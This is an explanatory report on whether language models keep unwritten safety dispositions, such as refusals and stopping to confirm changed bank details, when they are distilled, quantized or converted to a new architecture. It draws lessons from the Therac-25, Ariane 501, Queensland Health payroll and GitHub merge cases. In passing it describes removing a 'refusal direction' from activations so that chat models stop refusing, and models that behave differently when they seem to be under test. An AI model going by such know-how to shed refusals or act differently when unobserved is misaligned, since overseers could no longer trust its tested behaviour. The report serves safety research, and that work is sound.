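# Preserving implicit behaviours when AI models are distilled, quantized or moved to a new architecture

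## What implicit behaviour is, and how models are converted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks the next token using these probabilities. They depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Running such a model takes a lot of memory and computing time, so developers routinely turn a trained model into a replacement that needs less. They train a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation), store the weights with fewer bits (quantization), or swap parts of the network for parts that need less memory or computing time and retrain it briefly (architecture conversion). This report calls all three methods conversions, the starting model the original model, and the result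 the converted model.

Developers usually judge a converted model by benchmark scores, which cover a small part of what the original did. A trained model has a great many dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Nobody has a list of them, and some matter for safety. The question is which dispositions survive a conversion and how to find out.

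### Specified, tested, both or neither

Any model behaviour can be classified by whether a written specification calls for it and whether a test covers it. One convenient specification is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models.

Refusing to help make biological weapons is both specified and tested. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the "hard constraints", the few rules that no instruction can override, and public benchmarks include requests for such help. The constitution also calls for the model to behave consistently whether or not it appears to be under test. Ordinary tests do not cover this, because they only record behaviour under test, and evaluators who disguise a test may still not know whether some cue gave it away. Developers routinely test whether a model can find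 one sentence planted in a very long document, although the constitution has no clause about that ability.

Implicit behaviour is behaviour that is in neither the written specification nor the existing tests. For example, suppose a model is reconciling a company's invoices, and a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large payment. The model stops and asks someone to confirm the details, although the specification doesn't mention this and no test checks for it.

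The boundary between specified and implicit behaviour is blurry, and the constitution's approach makes it blurrier. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgment to strict rules, so most of what they want from Claude follows from general statements, if it follows from the text at all. They discuss a case much like the invoices, in which Claude finds evidence during a task that the business employing it is running a massive fraud. They note that the explicit guidelines don't cover it, then recommend raising concerns or declining to continue rather than taking drastic action. Their discussion mostly specifies what Claude should do in that case, but many similar cases remain unspecified.

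Safety-relevant dispositions can end up implicit because the situations that call for them are often rare and odd, so nobody thought to write them down or build a test. Training also produces dispositions that nobody chose. Askell and colleagues observe that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, and they expect parts of Claude's conduct not to fit their document. Some of these unchosen dispositions will be bad, and a perfectly faithful conversion would preserve those too.

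### Distillation

Distillation needs a teacher (the original) and a student, usually a smaller model. A training step runs both over the same piece of text and compares their probabilities for the next token at each position. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference, and leaves the teacher's alone. Write $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$ at some position. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

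$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The loss averages either the forward or the reverse KL divergence over all positions in the training text. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for missing things the teacher does. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for doing things the teacher would rarely do.

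For example, suppose the teacher starts a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a warning with probability 0.1. A student that gives the warning a probability of only 0.01 has a forward KL of 0.14 and a reverse KL of 0.07 (with natural logarithms). As the student's probability for the warning approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL stays below 0.11. Under reverse KL, the student can therefore drop the warning entirely and incur only a small penalty.

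A student trained with reverse KL would also have trouble getting the warning back. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each output. For forward KL, the gradient at a token is $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, which is nonzero whenever the student and teacher give the token different probabilities. For reverse KL, the gradient has a factor of $p_S(v)$, so it fades as the student's probability approaches zero, however much the teacher favours the token. The effect also appears in whole models. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that, for every teacher tested, forward KL raised the student's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and reverse KL lowered it.

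A second choice is which model generates the training text. In the older arrangement, the teacher does. The simplest variant discards the teacher's probabilities and trains the student to maximize the likelihood of the teacher's tokens, which amounts to estimating forward KL from a single sample at each position. The weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student never sees its own mistakes there, though in use it has to continue from text that contains them. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

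On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, but Piskorz and colleagues point out that the source of the text and the direction of the KL can be chosen independently, and they tested the combinations. With 1-billion-parameter Llama students and 8-billion-parameter teachers, the best average accuracy was almost the same whether the text came from the student (72%) or the teacher (73%). The direction of the KL made more difference, with forward KL giving 71–73% in every setting and reverse KL ranging from 35% to 72%.

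In a side experiment, they instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, a habit irrelevant to the task, and counted how often the student then answered in Spanish. With on-policy distillation and reverse KL, the student mostly kept answering in English. In every other configuration, it picked up the Spanish almost completely. They guess that a teacher given a half-finished English answer still assigns a reasonable probability to continuing in English, which is enough to satisfy reverse KL. This is useful if the habit is unwanted, but the same settings could also fail to transfer a wanted disposition if the teacher shows it mainly in text it generates itself.

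Engineers also approximate the comparison between teacher and student, since a full one needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The experiments in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) use only the top 16 tokens, so rare continuations, which may include the cautious ones, contribute nothing to the comparison.

### Quantization

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantizing to four bits means choosing 16 levels and moving every weight to one of them. For example, if the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, dividing a weight of 0.34 by the step gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. The file stores the integer 3, and when the model runs, the software multiplies it by 0.1 to get 0.3, an error of −0.04. Rounding changes any weight within the range by at most half a step, or 0.05.

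A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for the other weights in its group. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that all the weights in a group (128, say) share one step size, which is set by the largest weight. If the group above also contained a weight of 2.8, the step would have to grow to 0.4, so 0.34 would round to 0.4 and 0.15 would round to zero. Most competitive four-bit research methods therefore begin by rotating or rescaling the weights so that no single value is much larger than the rest, while leaving the layer's output unchanged.

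Rounding each weight to the nearest level uses no data. Better methods run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and pick the rounded weights that change each layer's output least on that sample. For each layer, they minimize $\lVert X\,\Delta W^{\top}\rVert^2$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text and $\Delta W$ holds the rounding errors.

An error adds to this sum only if it changes the layer's output on the calibration inputs. Suppose a pattern of input appears in a layer only when a request is dangerous, and the calibration set has no dangerous requests. Errors that affect only that pattern then add nothing to the sum, so the method can introduce them. This follows from the formula, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens in real models.

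### Architecture conversion

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, and MLP layers process each position separately. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer instead carries a fixed-size summary from token to token, so its computation per token stays constant. An architecture conversion replaces some or all of the attention layers with recurrent layers and keeps the rest of the network as a starting point.

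Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted the Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight transformers, as follows:

1. They copied the weights of each attention layer into a new recurrent layer.
2. They trained each new layer by itself to reproduce the output of the attention layer it came from, minimizing the mean squared error, with everything else frozen.
3. They put the new layers into the original one at a time and measured the damage. A quarter of the layers stayed as attention, namely those whose replacement hurt recall of earlier text a lot and common-sense reasoning only a little.
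4. They assembled the hybrid and trained it end to end on 1 billion tokens, with the original as teacher and a KL loss.
5. They fine-tuned it on another billion tokens, with longer texts and a lower learning rate.

The procedure used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the original models' pretraining data. The selection in step 3 would give no weight to a layer that mattered for declining dangerous requests but not for recall.

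*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) also matches layer outputs first, then trains all the weights on a mixture of next-token prediction and a KL loss over the top 256 tokens. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, describes a method with no teacher, in which the layers are swapped and the model is fine-tuned on text without further use of the original model's outputs.

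Hauzenberger and colleagues also found that models converted in earlier work often matched their originals on tests of language understanding and knowledge, but fell short when they had to write out a solution in mathematics or code. Averaging scores across benchmarks can hide such losses.

### What the procedures optimize

| Procedure | What it optimizes | On which text |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on teacher text | Likelihood of the teacher's tokens, or match to its probabilities | The teacher's responses to chosen prompts |
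| On-policy distillation | Match to the teacher's probabilities | The student's responses to chosen prompts |
| Quantization with calibration | Match to each layer's original output | A small calibration set |
| Architecture conversion | Match to layer outputs, then to the original's probabilities; task accuracy may decide which layers stay | Web text or instruction data |

Each of these targets is an average over a chosen set of text. Suppose a disposition appears on one prompt in 100,000, and the converted model has lost it so thoroughly that the KL divergence on those prompts is 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005, which no one would notice. If the chosen text never elicits the disposition, losing it does not change the loss at all.

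Implicit behaviours have some indirect protection during conversion. The same weights serve many behaviours, so a close match on ordinary text probably preserves many others, and small rounding errors may change a model only slightly. But no step in the procedure checks that these behaviours survive. Piskorz and colleagues compared two learning rates in experiments on small students. With forward KL, the students scored 71–73% on the target tasks at both rates. Across all configurations, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, a difference that could not be seen from the target scores alone.

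### Refusals, and how researchers measure them

Researchers can at least measure a model's disposition to refuse harmful requests by its refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that it declines. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and measures how often an attack gets a model to carry one out. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, with 20 rewordings of each instruction. It scores a response by whether it contains real help, so an apology followed by instructions does not count as a refusal.

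Refusal also corresponds to a pattern in a model's internal activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) finds this pattern by averaging the activations on harmful instructions and subtracting the average on harmless ones. The difference is called the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations made chat models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

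The word "single" in that title now looks too strong. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that the directions clearly differed. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety sets. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way. The choice of direction instead affected whether the model cited a policy, asked for missing context or politely deflected. A converted model could therefore refuse exactly as often as the original but in a quite different manner.

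## Therac-25 and Ariane 501: safety that depended on the old machine

Refusal rates and refusal directions describe a model by itself, but a system can also lose a safe behaviour when its software hardly changes, if that behaviour partly depended on something outside the software. Two cases from older engineering show this. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into Flight 501. In both cases, engineers had reused software from an earlier machine, where the same flaw had hurt no one.

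### The interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked

The Therac-25 treated tumours with a beam of accelerated electrons. It used the electrons directly for shallow tissue and converted the beam into X-rays for deeper tissue. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that X-ray mode needed roughly 100 times as much beam current as electron mode, because the filter that evens out the X-rays absorbs much of the beam. A rotating turntable put the equipment for each mode in the beam's path: magnets to spread out the electrons, or a target and filter for X-rays. The basic danger was a high current with the turntable in the wrong position.

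The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Both were versions of older machines that worked without a computer. Adding a computer made them more convenient to use, but they kept their standard interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe configuration. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

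AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software both moved the turntable and checked its position. AECL adapted the program from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the number.

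### The editing error

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened inside the software:

1. When the operator entered the mode, the software stored it as a code in two bytes of memory. One byte determined the turntable's position, and the other determined the beam settings.
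2. The data-entry routine read the second byte, looked up the settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, and the software marked data entry as complete. The mark recorded only that the cursor had been there, so it stayed in place when she went back up to edit.
4. The software should have noticed edits during the 8 seconds. It set several magnets in turn, with a delay for each, and looked for edits only while a certain flag was on. The delay routine switched the flag off at the end of its first run, so the software missed any edit made after that.
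5. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were up. A separate task read the first byte and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays.
6. The data-entry routine found data entry marked as complete and let the treatment go ahead. The software apparently had no check that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

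The screen showed electron mode and "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

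After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but did not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger it at will by editing the treatment data quickly, as experienced operators do. By then the centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine. Across all the machines, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

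### The same error in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. His centre used one to teach students, and whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trouble could then disappear for months. Borger found that the blown fuses were associated with certain ways of editing the settings, and he traced the failures to the error that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20 this error was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

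The Therac-20 thus shut down safely after a badly timed edit, a valuable behaviour that its software did not produce. A comparison of the relevant routines on the two machines would have shown the same error in both. That error had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired the Therac-20, but nobody had connected the blown fuses with a fault that could be dangerous on another machine.

A different error caused the last known overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the result was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

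AECL could easily fix the counter by setting it to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was no longer willing to rely on such fixes. As Leveson and Turner recount, an internal FDA memo said that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The agency demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final repairs also included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength, whatever software error caused it, even one that nobody had found.

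Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. The machine showed operators cryptic error messages, and AECL was slow to investigate complaints. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. The missing interlocks explain why the editing error was deadly on the Therac-25 but harmless on the Therac-20, but they don't explain all the accidents.

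### How Ariane 501 failed

The part that failed on Ariane 5 was the inertial reference unit, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one as a backup. Their design was almost the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had a good record, and no one had removed a safeguard from it. Furniss, writing for *Flight International*, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with the unit.

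The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that aligns the inertial reference unit before launch by working out the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stands still. Its results are meaningless once the rocket moves. On Ariane 4, engineers let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that they could resume a countdown interrupted late without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The engineers kept it anyway, and the Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

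The failure then unfolded in a few seconds:

1. The alignment function was still running about 30 seconds after lift-off. It was calculating a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, so the horizontal bias grew much larger than it ever had before.
3. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion raised an error.
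4. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore it apart, and it destroyed itself as designed.

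The shutdown rule made sense for the random hardware faults its designers had in mind, because if one unit failed, the other could take over. But a design error affects identical units in the same way, so the backup gave no protection.

### Why the value was unprotected and the tests missed it

The engineers had examined every operation that could raise this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting all seven would have used more computing time, and the project had limited the unit's workload to 80%. They protected four and left the others, including the horizontal bias, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

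The horizontal bias stayed well within range on Ariane 4 because of that rocket's early trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The source code did not explain why the three variables were left unprotected, so outside reviewers were unlikely to question the decision.

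The requirements did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so the supplier had no reason to test against it. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Engineers could have run that test on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals and rotating it on a turntable.

Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the fault. The project first planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and the simulator could not reproduce their signals precisely enough. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's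 software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

The Board called this a software design error. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued instead that the conversion procedure was correct and that the project had earlier failed to establish what range of values the new rocket would produce. He pointed out that the flight would also have failed if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip. The two accounts differ mainly on which engineers should have caught the problem, but in both, nobody checked an old limit against the new rocket.

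In recommendation R5, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers review all flight software and "identify all implicit assumptions made by the code and its justification documents" about the values that equipment supplies. They should then check these assumptions against the restrictions on using the equipment, and verify the range of every internal or communicated variable. In R10, the Board added that specifications and test requirements should include the trajectory.

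A written assumption can still be wrong. Some programmers proposed putting such limits into the code as assertions, conditions that a program checks as it runs. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* objects that the programmer who introduced a fault may also have to write the assertion meant to catch it. The Ariane engineers had considered the horizontal bias and reached the wrong conclusion, so R5 would have helped only if someone had compared their reasoning with the new trajectory.

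### A lost safeguard and a broken assumption

Therac-25 operators made the same ordinary, quick edits that people had made on the Therac-20, and the software mishandled them on both machines. The Therac-20 had hardware that made the error harmless, but AECL left it out of the Therac-25. In the Ariane case, the unit and its software were practically the same as before, but the new rocket gave them inputs that the designers had ruled out.

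This difference affects which tests would find the problem. To find a lost safeguard, engineers can list everything outside the software that blocks a bad result, then test the software with those protections disconnected. They can also check how often each protection activates, as Borger eventually did with the fuses. To find a broken assumption, they need to run the software on inputs from its new setting, because the Ariane unit would have kept passing tests that used Ariane 4 trajectories.

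Engineers can restore a lost safeguard even if nobody has found all the errors it guards against, but to fix a broken assumption they need to change the software or limit its inputs. On Ariane 5, switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have been enough, and the Board recommended doing so.

### What each implies for a converted model

Suppose a developer quantizes a language model and the new weights stay very close to the original ones. The original model probably ran inside a larger system, which might have included a filter on its answers, limits on the tools it could use, or a person who approved its actions. These safeguards play the same role as the Therac-20's protective circuits.

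For example, suppose the original model refuses 970 out of 1,000 harmful requests. A filter blocks 28 of the other 30 answers, so users receive only 2. The developer then releases the quantized model to run on people's own computers, without the filter. If quantization hasn't changed the model's behaviour, it still refuses 970 requests, but users now receive all 30 harmful answers. Comparing the two models' refusal rates would show no difference. The developer could have seen the risk in the filter's logs, which recorded the 28 blocked answers before the move.

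Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context. A claim that a converted model is as safe as the original therefore needs to cover the surrounding system too. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to record the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident. If no one has recorded why a filter is there, a team building a faster version may drop it as unnecessary.

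A conversion could break an assumption by leading people to use the model differently. Architecture conversion reduces the compute needed to process long texts, so a company that once gave its model single invoices might start giving it a supplier's entire history. The original model may have reliably questioned changed bank details on single invoices, but never faced a case where the change was 300 pages back. Its good record on short documents is little evidence of whether either model would question the change in a long one.

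Running the original model in the new setting helps separate these problems from damage done by the conversion. If both models fail to stop, the new inputs are probably the cause, but if only the converted model fails, the conversion probably changed something.

Ariane 501 also shows that a behaviour can survive a move and become harmful. Shutting down after an error was reasonable when a healthy backup could take over. Similarly, a model that stops and waits for approval is behaving safely when someone is there to give it, but in an unattended overnight job the same behaviour might leave a critical system half updated. Just as the backup unit failed along with the active one, a second copy of a converted model may be a poor check on the first, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

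### Where the analogy fails

Investigators of both accidents could read the code and find the faults, which were a routine that cleared a flag too early in the Therac-25 and an unprotected conversion in Ariane 501. Before the flight, the Ariane engineers could list every operation capable of raising an error. No one can make such a list for a trained network, because its weights are numbers with no comments or stated limits, and a refusal direction accounts for only part of one behaviour. Applying R5 to a model would require comparing the inputs used in training and testing with those expected in the new setting, which is much less precise than checking a variable against 32,767.

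But readable code did not prevent either accident. AECL wrote very little documentation for its software and refused to give users the source code. Several rounds of review missed the problem on Ariane. Reading the code helped much more once investigators knew roughly what to look for.

The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. The Ariane conversion worked up to an exact limit and then raised an error. A language model usually still produces fluent text when given an unfamiliar input, with nothing to indicate that a disposition has weakened. Repairs to a model are also harder to isolate, because retraining it to restore one behaviour adjusts weights that many other behaviours share. AECL could correct the Yakima counter with a small change to one routine.

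Finally, converting a model changes the model itself, whereas copying a program leaves its instructions unchanged. These accidents therefore help explain what can go wrong in the system around a model, but only experiments on converted models can show what happens inside one. Developers can give the original and converted models thousands of prompts and compare the answers, much as engineers run an old business system in parallel with its replacement to uncover undocumented rules.

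## Queensland Health's payroll and GitHub's merge code: recovering undocumented rules

In a parallel run, engineers give the same real inputs to an old system and its replacement, and compare the results before anyone relies on the new one. Queensland Health, the public health service of an Australian state, launched a new payroll system in March 2010 without a full parallel run. The system paid many employees the wrong amount and others nothing. In 2015 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, replaced the code that merges its users' work. Its engineers first compared the old and new code on tens of millions of merges, and reported no visible effects for users.

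The payroll project was much larger and messier, so the parallel run can't explain the whole difference. But both teams had to reproduce rules that nobody had fully written down.

### The pay rules and how the project gathered them

Queensland Health paid about 78,000 people through its old payroll software, LATTICE, which it had installed between 1996 and 2002. Many worked nights, weekends and public holidays, and their pay depended on union agreements and on industrial awards, which set pay and conditions for whole occupations. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, counted 221 "calculation groups", each with its own award rules. The document that defined the new system listed 300 business rules. Testers were supposed to check each rule against the groups it applied to, then try combinations, such as a nurse with a rostered day off, some overtime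 and a period on call. If every rule had applied to every group, testers would have had 66,300 pairs to check before trying any combinations.

Some awards were too complex for LATTICE, so payroll staff applied their rules by hand. Someone who read every line of LATTICE's code would still have missed those rules, just as someone who compared the Therac routines would have missed the Therac-20's protective circuits.

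The supplier of LATTICE planned to stop supporting it in mid-2008. In December 2007 the state hired IBM to build an interim replacement by the end of July 2008. They allowed about a month to work out what the system had to do, and the state paid IBM about 910,000 Australian dollars for that work. IBM started from a payroll system built for the state's Department of Housing and asked Queensland Health how its needs differed. The Housing system was a poor starting point because that department had only a few awards and no rostering.

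Queensland Health left out many of its requirements. IBM warned in writing that several unresolved issues might change the scope, and the state accepted the document anyway. Chesterman thought the best way to find the rules was perhaps to sit with payroll clerks and watch what they did each fortnight. Nobody did this, because it would have taken too long. One IBM manager had assumed that Queensland Health already had the information. The chief information officer of another Queensland health organisation told the inquiry that the same stage of a successful project had taken three years.

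### What testing found, and why the system went live

From January 2009, testers ran four rounds of user acceptance testing on the system to check whether it was ready for its users. They recorded 2,422 defects. Brett Cowan, who managed the last round for an outside firm, estimated that about 20% of these were false alarms or duplicates. In his round alone, testers recorded 1,007 defects, including 805 major ones and 14 "showstoppers".

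IBM had a list that linked each requirement to its tests, but Queensland Health never accepted it as complete and told Cowan not to use it. He instead worked with payroll experts to run realistic pay scenarios and check whether the pay was correct. Chesterman concluded that tests based only on IBM's list would have missed many of the faults because the list was incomplete.

Cowan's scenarios covered only a sample of the system. In January 2010 he warned that there would be many more problems after launch, and that he could not estimate how many or how serious. He said the state could either delay the launch for a full system test or accept that risk.

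Under the original rules, testing could not end while any major defect remained. In December 2009 the parties agreed that testing could end with major defects if there was a plan to manage them. They had already reclassified some major defects as minor. The project board launched the system on 14 March 2010, after ten abandoned attempts.

The board's main reason was fear that LATTICE would fail and leave everyone unpaid. A government team had kept it running since the supplier withdrew, but no one could guarantee that it would last. Chesterman did not need to decide how likely a failure was. He found that even if the risk was high, the board should have weighed it against Cowan's warnings and looked seriously for ways to keep LATTICE going. David Manfield, an expert witness, pointed out that the project team had decided early against a full parallel run and did not reconsider as the defects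 mounted.

After the launch, about 1,000 employees had to process data each fortnight so that staff could be paid, and the estimated cost was A$1.2 billion over eight years. In August 2013, the work still took more than 800 people (Queensland Government, 2013).

### Missing rules, a weak contract and poor management

The missing rules help explain why the system calculated the wrong pay. They also added to its cost, because neither side had the final say on what the original price covered. IBM's price rose from 6.2 million to 25.7 million Australian dollars through about 220 contract changes, many of them attributed to "missed" requirements. A better contract could have settled who paid for a missing rule, but someone would still have had to discover the rule.

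Management failures let known faults through. In late 2008, for example, the Monday pay run took over 10 hours in a test that allowed 6. IBM had agreed to terms that would have put it in default, but the state did not enforce them. Officials who were willing to relax the tests could have launched a faulty system even with a perfect list of rules.

The inquiry did not establish how many pay errors came from missing rules and how many from programming mistakes. IBM's testing manager estimated that between half and three-quarters of the defects affecting pay required a code change, but adding a missing rule also requires one. IBM blamed the pay errors on causes outside the software. Chesterman accepted that such causes existed but found that the software had contributed materially.

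### How GitHub compared its old and new code

GitHub's projects use Git, a program that tracks versions of files. When two people change the same project separately, Git merges their changes, or reports a conflict if the changes are incompatible. GitHub's old merge code was a script built around an outdated Git method, and it was slow because it wrote temporary files to disk. The new code used libgit2, a library that does the same work in memory.

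The old code had no major problems apart from its speed, so the engineers could not excuse new errors as the price of a new feature. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how they used Scientist, a software library that the company had written for comparing two versions of the same code:

1. They released the new code alongside the old, with the comparison switched off.
2. They switched it on for 1% of merge requests. Scientist ran both versions in random order and returned only the old version's result to the user. If the new version crashed, Scientist caught the error.
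3. Scientist compared the two results and logged any mismatch, along with details of the request.
4. The engineers looked for the cause of each mismatch and each slow run, fixed the code and released it again. As their trust grew, they increased the share of requests.
5. After four days of this, they ran the comparison on every request for 24 hours with no mismatches and no slow runs. They then switched to the new code and deleted the old.

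The whole replacement took about five days of part-time work. The mismatches had several causes, and the old code was responsible for some of them:

| What the log showed | Cause | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| The old code ran out of time and the new code finished | The old code was slow | Ignored these cases |
| The merges had different timestamps | The new code used the server's clock | Passed the time in with the request |
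| The old code deleted a file and the new code reported a conflict | The old code mishandled a file that one person had deleted and another had given a new file mode | Fixed Git |
| The old code accepted a merge that the new code called a conflict | The old code misread the number of conflicts | Fixed Git |
| The new code reported thousands of conflicts in an easy merge | The new code lacked a step for choosing the version to compare against | Added the step |

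The fourth case involved a file with exactly 768 conflicts. Git reported the number of conflicts as an exit code, with zero meaning a clean merge. The system kept only the lowest 8 bits of this code, so 768, like any multiple of 256, became zero. The Therac-25's Yakima counter overflowed in the same way. Git treated the file as clean and saved it with the conflict markers still inside.

In the last case, the developers of libgit2 had forgotten to implement a whole step of the calculation, GitHub's equivalent of a missing pay rule. The engineers had no list that included the step, and they found it because the old code's answers depended on it.

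Queensland Health could in principle have used the same approach, calculating pay in both systems and paying out only LATTICE's result. It would have learned more slowly, because there was only one pay run a fortnight. A parallel run from March to June would also have missed any rule that applied only at Christmas, though rerunning old pay periods could have filled that gap. GitHub also used stored cases when it later replaced libgit2 with a newer Git method called merge-ort. GitHub (2023) describes how its engineers compared the two on every open proposal for changes to the company's main code before using Scientist again on live requests.

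### Four ways to recover undocumented rules

Engineers can recover an old system's rules by reading its code, talking to its users, studying its logs and testing it directly, but each method misses some rules.

Code contains the exact conditions for a calculation, but often not the reasons for them, and it leaves out whatever people do by hand. Language models can speed up reading the code, but someone still has to run the old program to check that it follows the rules the models extract. Interviews can uncover the manual steps and the reasons, but people forget things they do automatically, so watching them work, as Chesterman suggested for the payroll clerks, can turn up rules that an interview misses. Logs of past inputs and results show which cases occur and how often, but don't cover cases that haven't come up yet.

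Direct testing can cover such cases. The programmer Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, argues that a system in use becomes, in a way, its own specification. People need to know when its behaviour changes, whether or not that behaviour was right. A characterization test records what the system does now. The blogger alvarogarcia7 (2016), in *quote characterization tests*, reproduces the recipe from Feathers's book, which works like this for a payroll:

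1. Set up the pay calculation so that a test can run it by itself.
2. Enter a nurse who works four hours of overtime on a public holiday, and write a test that expects her pay to be zero, which is certainly wrong.
3. Run the test. It fails and reports the real result, say $412.50.
4. Change the test to expect $412.50.
5. Repeat with another case.

The test now passes on the old system and will fail on any replacement that pays a different amount. It doesn't establish that $412.50 is correct, and ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) cautions that recorded behaviour may be neither correct nor desirable. If the nurse should have received $450, the test preserves the underpayment until someone checks the amount against the award.

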